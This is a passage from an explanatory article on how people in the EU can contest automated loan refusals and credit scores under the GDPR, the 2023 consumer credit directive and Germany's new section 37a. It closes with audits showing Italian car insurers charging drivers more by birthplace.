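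Poste has since updated its notice, and the bank has six months to correct its own. Both companies erased the woman's data during the investigation, as she had asked, no later than 33 months after her complaint. She did not get a new decision on the loan. Erasure can be a disadvantage for someone who still wants the loan, because the deleted file may contain the reason for the refusal, so such a person should ask for a copy first.

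### Whom to ask

Kerry Thornhill, who read both Italian decisions, describes the bank's account of the process in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026). The applicant learns only the final result, from Poste, and the credit analysis stays between the two companies. The bank can use a free-text field to tell Poste why it refused, so that Poste can pass the reason on. In this case, the field contained information from a credit information system.

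The employee at the counter therefore has to see some of the applicant's financial information to explain a refusal. After the complaint, Deutsche Bank told its staff to put less personal and credit data in these messages. This protects applicants' privacy, but it also means Poste can tell them less about the refusal. Applicants who want the full reason will have to get it from the bank, which they may never have dealt with directly.

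Even then, the bank may not be the right place to correct a mistake. The form on the staff portal had no field for salary because Poste, as the employer, supplied the figure. If that figure had been wrong, the complainant would have had to go to Poste. If a debt had been recorded wrongly, she would have had to go to the credit information system or the lender that had reported it. If both figures were right but the bank's limit on existing commitments was too strict, only Deutsche Bank could have reconsidered. A refused applicant who knows only the company they applied through is unlikely to work out which of these to contact.

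*Contestability* makes a similar point with a hypothetical applicant who disputes the bank's standard rather than her figures. If the privacy notice names only the intermediary, she sends her request to a company that didn't make the decision. With a correct notice, she knows which company to contact, but the notice doesn't include the reasons for the decision. The Garante did not examine whether the reasons in this case were adequate.

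The authority also did not find that software had made the decision, or discuss Articles 15 and 22. The companies mentioned "pre-scoring" codes and a score based on Poste account data, but this was their own description, not a finding. Someone refused by an algorithm can cite the case to learn which companies hold their data. The Berlin and Hamburg cases are much more useful for the right to an explanation or a review.

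### What a complaint can and cannot do

Anyone can complain to an authority under Article 77 GDPR without a lawyer, and the authority can question the bank, which helps people who don't know how it reached its decision. Under Article 58, the authority can also order the bank to comply with a person's request to exercise their rights, which should include a request for human review of an automated refusal. But it can't award compensation or order the bank to issue the card.

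The size of a fine is also a poor guide to what happened to the person who complained. Apostol reports in *Poste Italiane and Postepay Fined €12.5 Million for Illegally Processing Personal Data* that the Garante fined Poste and its payment subsidiary €12.5 million over intrusive fraud detection in an app. Poste contested the findings. The amount is 260 times Poste's fine in the loan case, but the app case concerned millions of users.

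The authority may also side with the company. HmbBfDI describes a woman who reported damage to her liability insurer because she thought her animal had caused it. An expert concluded that temperature differences had caused it, and the insurer refused to pay and reported her to the HIS, a database that German insurers use to warn each other about suspicious claims. She said she had acted in good faith and asked for the entry to be erased.

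The authority rejected her complaint. She had presented as fact an assumption that turned out to be wrong, and the insurer could treat this as suspicious without proving that she had intended fraud. She sued, as Article 78 allows, and the Hamburg administrative court dismissed her claim on 30 September 2025.

This is a harsh result for what may have been an honest mistake, especially as the authority says that an HIS entry stigmatises people. Insurers do need a way to spot repeated false claims, and they usually have to rely on the customer's account of what happened. Still, she might have had more success asking under Article 16 for the entry to state that nobody had established fraud.

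### Going to court, and asking for money

A person can also sue the company directly under Article 79. The Court of Justice held in 2023 (C-132/21) that people may pursue such a lawsuit and a complaint at the same time and independently of each other.

Courts are attractive because they can issue an order for one particular person. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit bureau four weeks to provide a proper explanation. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a man in Bremen, Germany, won a case against SCHUFA after arguing that its automatic scoring had disadvantaged him. But the claimants in Munich and Landshut lost, and in Germany the losing side generally pays the other side's costs, a risk that can outweigh the value of a refused card.

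Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation if a breach of the regulation caused them harm. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 (C-300/21) that a breach alone isn't enough, but that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The harm can be financial or non-material, such as damage to someone's reputation. The company isn't liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

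The loan applicant with the false debt has a fairly clear claim. Suppose the first lender would have lent her €3,000 over three years at 7% but refused because of the false entry, and she then borrowed elsewhere at 11%. The error caused her to pay about €200 more in interest. She still has to show which company was responsible for it.

The man in Berlin would find this harder. The authority established that the bank had failed to explain its decision, but an explanation might only have told him that he didn't qualify. To recover the cost of not having a card, he would have to show that he would have received one if the bank had followed the rules, and he would probably need the missing explanation to show that. Article 82 is therefore more useful against wrong data than against a failure to explain a decision, and even awards for wrong data can be small, like the €500 given to the mobile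 phone customer.

### Acting together

Under Article 80, a non-profit organisation can represent someone before an authority or a court. The best known is noyb, a Vienna-based organisation that specialises in enforcing data protection law. It represents a complainant in a case about automated decisions before Austria's Datenschutzbehörde (2025). The complaint, dated 29 August 2024, names both the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier. This makes it harder for either company to say the other is responsible, and the complainant doesn't have to know in advance which of them made the decision.

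noyb also looks for patterns beyond this one person's complaint. It accuses CRIF, a credit bureau that also runs one of Italy's credit information systems, of collecting data from address publishers, phone companies, banks and online platforms in ways that people often can't trace. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, noyb also alleges that explanations of the scoring are often inadequate and that the bureau relies on unlawful automated decisions.

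Since June 2023, EU rules on representative actions have also let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over GDPR breaches. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice or award compensation. Their claims also need careful drafting, as the association that sued over phone contract data found.

A group action works best when the company has treated everyone the same way, for instance by sending thousands of people the same uninformative letter. One judgment can then settle whether the letter was good enough. Compensation for refused loans is harder to claim as a group, because one member may have lost a cheap loan through a false entry while another would have been refused anyway.

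## The right to a review of a loan refusal since November 2026

Since 20 November 2026, an applicant who is refused a loan can ask the lender to review the decision. As far as the authorities reported, the refused applicants in Berlin, Hamburg and Italy got no such review. The right comes from Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new consumer credit directive. Unlike the GDPR, a directive generally creates duties for private companies only once a member state has turned it into national law. Germany did so with the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) of 12 May 2026. This law put the right to a review into section 30 of the Federal Data Protection Act and new rules on scoring into section 37a.

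### Credit inside and outside the rules

The directive covers ordinary consumer loans, now including those under €200. In *Umsetzung Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Hamburg research institute iff says that including these small loans is probably the most important change. The directive also covers "buy now, pay later" offers, which let a customer take the goods at once and pay a finance company later.

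Purchases on a shop's own invoice are often exempt from the right to a review. Under the German law, a seller may give customers up to 50 days to pay without legally granting credit, if it charges nothing for the delay and no third party is involved. For large online retailers, the limit is 14 days. A large online shop that doesn't offer "pay by invoice" to a customer it distrusts may therefore not owe the customer a review. If a payment company would have financed the purchase, the customer can ask that company for a review.

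The German law also exempts cards from a bank or payment institution if the month's spending must be repaid within 40 days, without interest and for only a small fee. Many people would call these credit cards, so whether the applicants in Berlin and Hamburg could use the new right today would depend on which kind of card they had wanted.

The right to a review in section 30 doesn't cover mortgages. A German lender must still tell mortgage applicants if a bureau's report led to the refusal or if software helped assess them.

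### What a lender may look at

Under Article 18(3), the lender must assess the applicant using relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the type, length, size and risks of the loan. A lender would struggle to justify demanding a year of bank statements for a €150 purchase. The lender must also verify the information appropriately, where necessary against independently verifiable documents.

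The lender may not use the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin or trade union membership, and it may not treat social networks as a source. The binding text prohibits the use of special categories, although the European Parliament's online summary reads as if the lender merely didn't have to include them.

This limit can be hard to apply, because a bank statement that proves someone's income may also show union dues, a church donation and payments to a clinic. Muller's slides for the European consumer organisation BEUC list health, political opinions and sexual orientation among the things account data can reveal. A lender needs the rent payments on the statement and has to ignore the clinic payments, but an applicant can hardly check whether the lender's software ignored them.

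Article 18(11) also bars lenders from basing the assessment exclusively on a person's credit history, but it doesn't clearly stop them from letting one factor decide the outcome. An applicant seems to have a good argument against a bank that refuses everyone whose bureau score is below a fixed cut-off. However, the bank can answer that it did collect information on income and expenses, and that the low score was enough to refuse.

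### Why "involves" reaches further than "solely"

Article 18(8) of the directive applies where the creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. Muller's slides describe this as an extension of scope compared with the GDPR, whose Article 22 applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

Suppose a loan officer opens an applicant's file, reads the score of 85.8%, glances at her payslip and refuses the loan. To contest this under the GDPR, the applicant would have to argue that the officer simply adopted the computer's result, or turn to the bureau and show that the bank relied heavily on its score. Under the directive, she can request a review if software processed her data at any point in the assessment, whether or not the officer had a real choice.

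Taken literally, "automated processing" includes even a spreadsheet that subtracts rent from salary, so the right should apply to nearly every application for consumer credit. The article contains no exception for simple software. A lender might object that the legislature had something more sophisticated in mind, and the recital on this right does begin with AI systems, but it then grants human intervention "whenever" the assessment involves automated processing.

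A borrower can also ask for an explanation if she gets the loan but a mediocre score adds two percentage points to her interest rate. The Federal Court of Justice's October rulings on the GDPR had left this uncertain. It is less clear whether she can have the rate itself reviewed, because the review covers the decision on granting the credit, and the bank did grant it. Article 13 at least requires the lender to tell her if it used automated processing to personalise its offer.

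### The three rights against the lender

Article 18(8) describes human intervention as three rights. One is the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. Under recital 56, the explanation should also include the main variables (European Union, 2023). Neither text mentions exact weights or what the result would have been with different data. Still, the lender itself must now explain the assessment. It can no longer refuse on the ground that the score belongs to the bureau, because it knows its own cut-off and rules.

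The borrower can also give the lender her point of view, for instance by explaining that she missed a bill because she was in hospital. The directive doesn't expressly require the lender to reply.

Finally, she can ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. In a review of the decision alone, the bank might confirm that it refuses everyone below 90% without checking whether 85.8% was right. If it reviewed only the assessment, it could accept that she had been in hospital and still apply the cut-off.

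Article 18(8) seems to entitle the borrower to obtain a review, not only to request one, because its opening words entitle her to obtain human intervention as a whole. A bank might argue otherwise, because the article says she may "request and obtain" an explanation but only "request" a review. The German version avoids this problem by giving her a right to the review itself.

None of this gives the applicant a right to credit. According to recital 56, a review need not lead to a loan, and recital 54 preserves the lender's freedom of contract even after a positive assessment. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so an employee who sympathises with an applicant but still thinks she probably can't repay has to refuse. Germany used to let lenders make ordinary consumer loans as long as there were no serious doubts about repayment,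 but has now adopted this stricter test.

Under the directive, a bank that wrongly rates a borrower as reliable and signs the contract can't later cancel the loan because its assessment was flawed, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. An applicant wrongly rated as unreliable has less protection, because she can require the bank to review its decision but can't require it to lend.

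### One refusal, from notice to review

Suppose the applicant with somebody else's €640 debt in her file applies for a €3,000 loan on 23 November 2026. The bank's software rejects the application the next day because her score of 85.8% is below the 90% cut-off.

The bank has to inform her of the refusal without delay. It must also tell her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. If a refusal is based on a database check, EU law (Article 19) also requires the lender to state, free of charge, the result of the check, details of the database and the categories of data involved. In this case the letter should name the credit bureau, give the score and list payment defaults as a category.

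She should keep this letter in case she later demands an explanation from the bureau under the GDPR. A letter in which the bank attributes its refusal to the bureau's report is stronger evidence than a refusal that merely came soon after the score. But the bank has to give her the details of the database only if the report led to the refusal, so it can leave them out if it says it refused her because her rent was too high.

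Next she asks the bank for an explanation. It replies that her income and expenses were fine and that it refused the loan only because of her score. The bank can't tell her why the score is 85.8%, so she asks the bureau. Its answer includes the data and criteria it used, and she finds the €640 debt there.

(Another new rule might have alerted her earlier, since consumers must now learn within 30 days that a database has registered arrears on a credit agreement. But an ordinary phone bill isn't a credit agreement, and the bureau could have sent the notice to the namesake's address.)

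She uses the complaint procedure that Article 19 requires to dispute the entry with the bureau, and asks the bureau not to use the entry while checking it. Without the debt, her score is 95.3%. She then writes to the bank that the debt was never hers, encloses the bureau's confirmation, and asks for a review of the assessment and the decision. An employee requests a new score, sees that it is above the cut-off, and approves the loan.

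The bank could instead tell her that the score was 85.8% on 24 November, that the software applied the cut-off correctly, and that the review is therefore finished. The directive doesn't state whether the reviewer has to look at the data as they were on the day of the refusal or as they are now. The better view is that the reviewer can't ignore the correction, because Article 18(3) requires accurate information and this score was calculated from a false entry. If the reviewer could ignore it, the review would seem to have little purpose.

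Article 18 sets no deadline for the explanation or the review. It also doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or authority, whether the bank must give reasons for the outcome, or whether it must keep its original interest rate available in the meantime. The bureau has about a month to answer her under the GDPR, but the bank could take longer without breaching any fixed time limit. A favourable review in January won't help her much if she needs the €3,000 for a used car that the seller is holding until Friday.

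Germany didn't fill these gaps. Under section 43 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the authorities can fine a lender that fails to send the required notices or that uses special categories of personal data or social network data from a bureau's database. They can't use that section to fine a lender for refusing a review. The legislature did add sections 30 and 37a to the provisions that consumer associations can enforce through injunctions, so an association could seek one against a bank that routinely ignores requests.

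### Germany's new scoring rule

The directive deals mainly with the lender, while section 37a applies to any company that creates or uses a score. Section 37a replaces the old section 31 and is Germany's response to the Court of Justice's ruling in the SCHUFA case, which required safeguards that section 31 lacked.

It creates an exception to the ban in Article 22 GDPR for two situations. A company may score a person's future behaviour to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. A credit bureau may score someone's ability and willingness to pay, taking debts into account. The exception also covers contracts other than loans, so it can help someone refused by a phone company.

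The conditions include a list of data that may not be used in a score. This list is longer than the directive's, but the directive's limits apply to the whole assessment, not only to a score.

| Data | Article 18 of the directive | Section 37a, for scores |
|---|---|---|
| Health, religion and other special categories | Banned | Banned |
| Social networks | Not permitted as a source | Banned |
| Age, gender, name | No specific ban | Banned |
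| Address | No specific ban | Banned |
| Payments into and out of bank accounts | Allowed where necessary and proportionate | Banned |

The *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the report of the parliamentary committee that drafted the final version, gives the reasons for each ban. The old law only prohibited scores based *exclusively* on addresses, so a bureau could still use them if it added one other fact. The committee thought that this made the ban too easy to evade and did too little against discrimination, and it now regards any use of address data in such a score as unlawful. Scores based on how the neighbours pay therefore can't rely on the new exception. Companies may still use an address to send letters or detect fraud.

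The ban on using address data applies less clearly to someone who loses points for moving house, which people complained about after SCHUFA introduced its new score. The move-in date is arguably address data. SCHUFA could answer that the ban is meant to stop people being marked down for living in a bad neighbourhood, and that the date gives no information about the neighbourhood. The wording favours the customer, because it covers address data in general and the committee allowed no exceptions within the scope of section 37a.

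The ban on using age is easier to get around because section 37a doesn't expressly cover substitutes such as the age of a person's oldest credit card.

Section 37a also limits which unpaid debts a bureau may count, mostly as the old law did. If the customer disputes a debt, written reminders still aren't enough for it to count. But a debt can also count if the arrears would allow the creditor to end the contract without notice, and the law then requires only a warning that a bureau might take the debt into account. A large phone bill may therefore count even if the customer disputes it.

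### What a bureau must disclose

On request, anyone who creates such scores must now tell a person four things:

- the personal data and criteria used
- how categories of criteria, and the individual criteria that affect the score most, are weighted against each other
- how much the particular score tells you
- the scores created and who received them

The company has to keep the necessary information for a year. According to the Bundestag committee, businesses saw this as the main change, because some had been deleting the data much sooner.

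Two of these items, the weighting of the most influential criteria and how informative the score is, closely match the orders against SCHUFA that the Federal Court of Justice overturned in October. The legislature has now written both into the statute, so German law includes a right to this information, but it is still unsettled how many criteria count as the most influential. Someone who sues should probably ask for a specific number of criteria instead of copying the statute's wording, since the court found similar wording too vague to enforce.

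To describe how much a score tells you, the committee suggests a Gini coefficient, along with a comparison with other parts of the population. In credit scoring, the coefficient measures how well a model separates people who later pay from people who don't. Take one person from each group at random. If A is the probability that the one who pays had the higher score (counting ties as half), then

Gini = 2A − 1

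A model that guesses is right in half of pairs and scores 0, one that is right in 80% of pairs scores 0.6, and a perfect one scores 1. The coefficient is useful for assessing the bureau's model, but it does not show whether 85.8% is right for the loan applicant, since a model with an excellent coefficient will still be wrong about anyone whose file contains a stranger's debt.

As worded, the duty to disclose doesn't depend on a refusal, so somebody who plans to buy a flat next year could ask now which criteria are lowering their score. The October judgments didn't allow this under the GDPR. The duty should also cover a base score that SCHUFA calculates only for the person concerned, provided the calculation takes debts into account.

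### A decision by a person, twice

Section 37a(5) gives people the right to contest a decision based on such a score, to state their view and to have a human being decide. The right to a human decision is slightly stronger than the right to "human intervention" in the GDPR. But the committee explains that each company is responsible only for its own decisions, so the applicant still has to write to both the bureau, whose employee can decide about the score, and the bank, whose employee can decide about the loan. The wording is also hard to apply to bureaus, because it refers to decisions *based on* scores, while the Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision. A bureau might therefore argue that it has nothing to review.

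The committee evidently expects bureaus to carry out reviews. It assumed that people make eight million requests a year to SCHUFA and its competitors, that 5% of them get a result that isn't positive, and that 5% of those contest it:

8,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 20,000 cases a year

The committee allowed 15 minutes for each case at €34 an hour, or €170,000 a year for the whole industry. It calls the number of cases a very rough estimate. The 15 minutes are more worrying, because they have to cover getting the data and drafting a reply. That may be enough time to confirm that a formula ran correctly, but it is hardly enough to ask a phone company whether its debtor was born in 1988 or 1991, wait for the answer and consider it.

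### Objections to the German rule

Section 37a leaves the GDPR's other exceptions in place, including explicit consent. The far-right AfD, which voted against the law in committee, objected that if the bans make ordinary scores less informative, lenders can offer better terms to people who agree to let them use more data, and most people will agree. It also argued that good scores protect people from loans they can't afford.

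The directive bans the use of special categories of data and data from social networks in consumer lending, and its text has no exception for consent. But a lender could well ask an applicant to let it include her account data in a score. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who would pay four percentage points more if she refused could reasonably claim that she didn't consent freely, though she would have to go to court to establish that.

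Businesses wanted more certainty, and the telecoms association VATM called for a clear legal basis in the Federal Data Protection Act in its lobbying register entry *Rechtssichere Rahmenbedingungen für Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfungen im Zuge der Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2025). The committee expressly declined to treat section 37a as such a basis. The section lifts the ban on automated decisions, but a bureau must still justify its use of the data under the GDPR's ordinary rules, usually by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh the person's. This requirement fits the SCHUFA ruling, under which a national law can't settle that balance in advance.

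In *Überschuldungs- und Datenschutz in der Kreditvergabe stärken*, the consumer federation vzbv wanted lenders to keep sensitive information out of credit checks and to ask for data mainly in line with the risk to the borrower. The new rules do much of this. The consumer group Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, in *Datenschutz bei automatisierter Entscheidungsfindung und Profiling sicherstellen* (2024), wanted people to choose whether companies may use their data for automated decisions at all. However, where the conditions of Section 37a are met, a person can contest the result but can't refuse the procedure.

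Parts of section 37a may also conflict with EU law. The directive fully harmonises the rules it covers, as the German government told parliament, so member states generally can't be stricter or more lenient. Article 18(3) lets a bank assess income and expenses using relevant internal sources, which surely include its own customer's current account. German law forbids the bank to use the payments in that account in a score. The natural defence is that section 37a implements the GDPR, not the directive, and that the directive leaves the GDPR untouched. The committee added that special legal duties to consider income remain in force. That may make the rule compatible with EU law, but it also makes its scope less clear, because software that uses the salary and rent on a bank statement to estimate how likely a customer is to repay does what the directive asks for and what section 37a appears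 to prohibit.

The duty to disclose has a different weakness. The GDPR lets member states write their own safeguards when they permit automated decisions. A score that nobody relied on isn't such a decision, so a bureau can argue that Germany had no power to require more than the GDPR does in that case. If a court accepted this, people would again have to prove a refusal first. The bureau would have to overcome the law's wording, which attaches the duty to creating a score, but its argument about Germany's power is serious.

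### Countries that were late

Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025, a year before the rules began to apply. Most missed the date, and on 30 January 2026 the European Commission gave more than 20 countries two months to report their measures, according to MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026). CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 that had not reported full implementation of the credit directive, among them Germany, Austria, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. Only Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia were not on the list. A country that was late in January could still have a law in place by November. Germany published its law almost six months after the deadline, and it took effect on the day the rules began to apply.

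If a country has not put the directive into national law, a borrower generally can't enforce it against a private bank. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the borrower may be able to claim damages from the state, though this takes a lot of effort for a €3,000 loan. She can still use the GDPR, which applies throughout the EU without national legislation, but she generally has to show that the decision was based solely on automated processing.

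Austria has to give borrowers the same three rights against lenders as Germany, because Article 18 leaves little room for national differences. But section 37a is German law, so a customer in Vienna who wants an Austrian credit bureau to explain a score can't invoke it. He still has to rely on the GDPR and on the Austrian ruling that requires findings about a specific decision. If he asks after a bank has refused him a loan, the bank's refusal notice may supply the proof he needs.

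## Car insurance prices in Italy: an audit of quotes

The new right to a review covers loans but not insurance. A driver who suspects her car insurance costs too much still has to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, and she first has to find out whether anything is wrong with the price. *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) investigated insurers' pricing by requesting thousands of quotes for fictitious drivers.

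### Two thousand invented drivers

Italian car owners must have liability insurance before they use a public road, and almost half of motor premiums in 2017 came through comparison websites. The researchers used one of the best-known sites, whose form has fields for the driver's sex and place of birth.

The researchers tested 2,160 invented driver profiles that varied in seven attributes. The drivers were men and women aged 18, 25 or 32, born in Milan, Rome, Naples, Romania, Ghana or Laos, and living in one of the three Italian cities. They had one of two cars, drove 10,000 or 30,000 kilometres a year, and belonged to different claims classes, which sum up a driver's accident history on a scale from 1 (best) to 18 (worst). The profiles covered every combination except 18-year-olds in the more powerful car, which Italian law doesn't let them drive.

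Insurers change their prices over time and websites run experiments on visitors, so quotes from different days are hard to compare. The researchers therefore requested twelve quotes in a row, in random order, for driver profiles that differed only in sex and birthplace. They then repeated the first query to see how much the price varied for an identical profile, but because of a design mistake they did this for only 71 of the 180 groups of twelve. They collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies over 17 days in July 2020.

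### What a birthplace costs

The cheapest quote stayed within €5 in 93% of cases when the researchers repeated a query, but in only 30% when they changed the driver's birthplace from Milan to Ghana. The driver born in Ghana usually got the higher price. The median difference was €57, and in 5% of pairs it was at least €553. Drivers born in Naples also got higher quotes than drivers born in Milan who lived in the same city and drove the same car.

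Changing the driver's sex made no difference at the median, but it changed the cheapest quote by more than €5 in 22% of pairs, sometimes in the woman's favour and sometimes in the man's.

To check whether the comparison site was responsible, the researchers requested 288 quotes from one insurer's own website in December 2020, all for 32-year-olds with good claims records. A birthplace in Ghana or Laos added a median of €213 to the price, and at least €1,116 in one pair of quotes out of twenty.

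An insurer once told the Italian authorities that it used birthplace as a sign of where someone had learned to drive. That can't explain this surcharge, because the website asked when the driver came to Italy, and the researchers entered a date two years before the driver got a licence. Claims statistics for people born in Laos can't explain it either, since only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy. The figures for Ghana and Laos were identical, so the company probably puts both countries in one class and charges people born in Laos for accidents that people from other countries had.

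Four of the nine companies apparently used neither sex nor birthplace, so an insurer can evidently do business in Italy without them.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the experiment in January 2024 with 7,680 queries and a partly different set of birthplaces. The table shows the median surcharge compared with an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

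| Birthplace | Cheapest quote, 2020 | Average of five cheapest, 2020 | Cheapest quote, 2024 | Average of five cheapest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | €10 | €7 | €8 | €2 |
| Naples | €27 | €53 | €29 | €113 |
| Romania | €17 | €39 | not tested | not tested |
| Ghana | €57 | €84 | not tested | not tested |
| Laos | €56 | €78 | not tested | not tested |
| Morocco | not tested | not tested | €125 | €252 |
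| China | not tested | not tested | €103 | €128 |

The higher figures for Morocco and China show that insurers were still charging some drivers more because of their birthplace. They don't prove that surcharges for foreign-born drivers have doubled, because the two studies used different countries and a different mix of drivers. The figures for Naples suggest that drivers who always take the cheapest offer avoid much of the surcharge.

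### Offers that never appear

The site also showed some drivers fewer offers. In 2020, 18-year-olds saw 7.1 quotes on average and 32-year-olds saw 9.8. One company never quoted for 18-year-olds, and another never quoted for the worst claims class. A third company quoted for every driver in Milan and Rome but for only 26% of those in Naples.

Drivers pay more when the cheapest offers are missing from their page. In 26% of the pairs that differed only in age, the company with the cheapest quote for the 32-year-old didn't appear on the 18-year-old's page. Missing offers also account for most of the largest price gaps between men and women. In 84% of the pairs in which the woman fared worst relative to the man, the company with his cheapest quote was missing from her page.

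Italian insurers must offer liability cover to every driver, however risky. The insurance supervisor, IVASS, noticed missing offers in 2014 when it tested seven profiles on six comparison sites, and some sites attributed them to technical timeouts. Timeouts are unlikely to be the main cause, because repeated queries for an identical driver returned a different number of offers in only 17% of cases, and then the difference was only one offer.

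By 2024 the pattern was less clear. Rondina and colleagues found that one company still quoted less often for riskier drivers, but another quoted almost only for drivers in the worst claims class. A third quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco.

### From invented drivers to real insurers

Audits like these measure how a price changes with an input, but they can't show why an insurer set prices that way. They also can't show how many people pay a surcharge, since the invented drivers aren't a representative sample. A quote isn't always the final price. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Rc auto*, IVASS found that 91% of contracts signed in the second quarter of 2026 included a discount, on average €212. Neither audit tested whether foreign-born customers get the same discounts.

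Neither audit names the insurers, which makes the results hard to use against any of them. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated systems, used the same method and identified four: Genertel, Mps, Quixa and Con.Te. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, Genertel denied using birthplace as a pricing factor and said that invented data create unreal profiles. The objection to invented data is a weak defence, because IVASS also tests the market with invented profiles.

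Mps said that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and on quieter roads, so they have fewer accidents. That might justify a discount for a Neapolitan in Rome, but it can't explain a surcharge for drivers born in Ghana, since any of them living in Italy also live away from their birthplace.

In June 2026, Italy's competition authority opened an inquiry into car insurance under an agreement with IVASS. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's list of the inquiry's topics includes claims classes and whether complicated offers make comparison tools less effective, but not birthplace.

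### Sex, ethnic origin and place of birth

EU law doesn't let insurers charge men and women different premiums. A 2004 directive banned the practice but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged Belgium's exception. In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09), the Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) struck down the provision allowing such exceptions, with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and unequal treatment could have continued indefinitely.

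The Court didn't dispute that sex can predict claims, and the change made some people worse off. In a survey of Italian prices reported by Blitz Quotidiano, the average premium for an 18-year-old woman with a small petrol car rose by 12% in a year, while the premium for a man with the same profile fell by 6.4%.

Insurers may still record a driver's sex and use other factors that correlate with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) give the example of engine size, which can raise a price even if men drive more powerful cars on average.

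Directive 2000/43 is the main law on discrimination based on ethnic origin. It prohibits such discrimination in the supply of goods and services, with no exception for insurance statistics. It also covers indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. But it doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), a Danish company that financed car purchases had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. The Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination, holding that a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnic origin. The ruling makes it harder to use the directive to challenge a surcharge for people born in Ghana, although a surcharge is a harsher measure than a request for a passport.

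In 2010, a Tunisian man sued the insurer Genialloyd, which had quoted him €597 for a truck and then added €170 when it noticed his nationality. The company ended the case by dropping citizenship from its pricing, according to the Italian website Cronache di ordinario razzismo. In 2012, the national anti-discrimination office, UNAR, recommended that all insurers charge Italians and foreigners the same, and the European Commission considered prices based on citizenship to be a breach of EU law. In a November 2014 letter quoted by Cronache di ordinario razzismo, the insurance regulator, IVASS, asked insurers not to take a customer's country of birth into account.

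The letter is a non-binding request. It also mentions only the *country* of birth, so it doesn't clearly cover the surcharge for being born in Naples. Rondina and colleagues cite a 2021 EU directive as a general ban on surcharges for nationality, but the relevant provision concerns only how an insurer treats a customer's claims history from a previous insurer.

### Why insurers want to tell drivers apart

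Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who cost it €300 a year on average and 1,000 who cost €600, and charges everyone €450. A rival that can tell the groups apart offers the lower-cost group a policy for €350. Those customers leave, and the first insurer keeps the customers who cost €600 and pay €450. Insurers argue that they therefore have to price by risk, and that doing so spares careful drivers from paying for other people's accidents.

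Swiss insurers openly apply this argument to nationality, which they are allowed to use because Switzerland is outside the EU. Their association, SVV, quotes an official reply to parliament that such prices are not unlawful discrimination if they have a statistical basis. SVV argues that some drivers pay more because people of their nationality statistically have more accidents, not because of the nationality itself.

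The competition argument is much weaker when the law bans a factor for every insurer, because rivals can't use it to undercut either. The fairness argument still applies under a ban, as the example of the 18-year-old women shows. But it justifies only factors that predict claims, and no insurer can have reliable figures for a few dozen people from Laos. It also doesn't justify charging a driver with a long record in Italy based on the records of strangers who share the driver's country of birth.

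### A postcode instead of a birthplace

Fabris and colleagues tested for "fairness through unawareness", which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same result. If *s* and *s′* are two birthplaces, *x* is everything else about the driver, and *f* calculates the price, then

f(s, x) = f(s′, x)

An insurer that never looks at birthplace passes this test automatically, but it can still charge foreign-born drivers more on average if it uses a factor correlated with birthplace. This is called proxy discrimination, and postcode is the usual example.

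Suppose an insurer sets prices by postcode and never uses anyone's birthplace. Two postcodes have 1,000 drivers each. In the first, 600 were born abroad and everyone pays €600. In the second, 100 were born abroad and everyone pays €400. Foreign-born drivers then pay about €571 on average and Italian-born drivers about €462, a gap of roughly €110.

Whether this is unjust depends largely on the cost of claims. If drivers in the first postcode cost the insurer €200 more, it can say that it is pricing accidents and thefts. If they cost only €100 more, half the gap has no such justification. An outsider can't easily work this out, because only the insurer knows what its own customers cost.

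Researchers faced this problem in the United States. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) analyses quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for the same 30-year-old teacher, with the same car and no accidents, in 923 postcodes. Average premiums were 35.5% higher in postcodes where minorities formed the majority. The test accounts for average claims costs in each area, but the industry had objected that these averages don't match each insurer's own risk. The result also depends on the statistical method. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, the usual formula showed no evidence of a proxy effect at any of the 34 companies, while a corrected formula showed evidence of one at all of them.

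In the 2024 audit, living in Naples instead of Milan raised the cheapest quote by €147 at the median. Rondina and colleagues point out that Milan had more accidents and road deaths per inhabitant. That doesn't show that the Naples price is too high, because insurers also pay for dents, thefts (if the policy covers them) and fraudulent claims.

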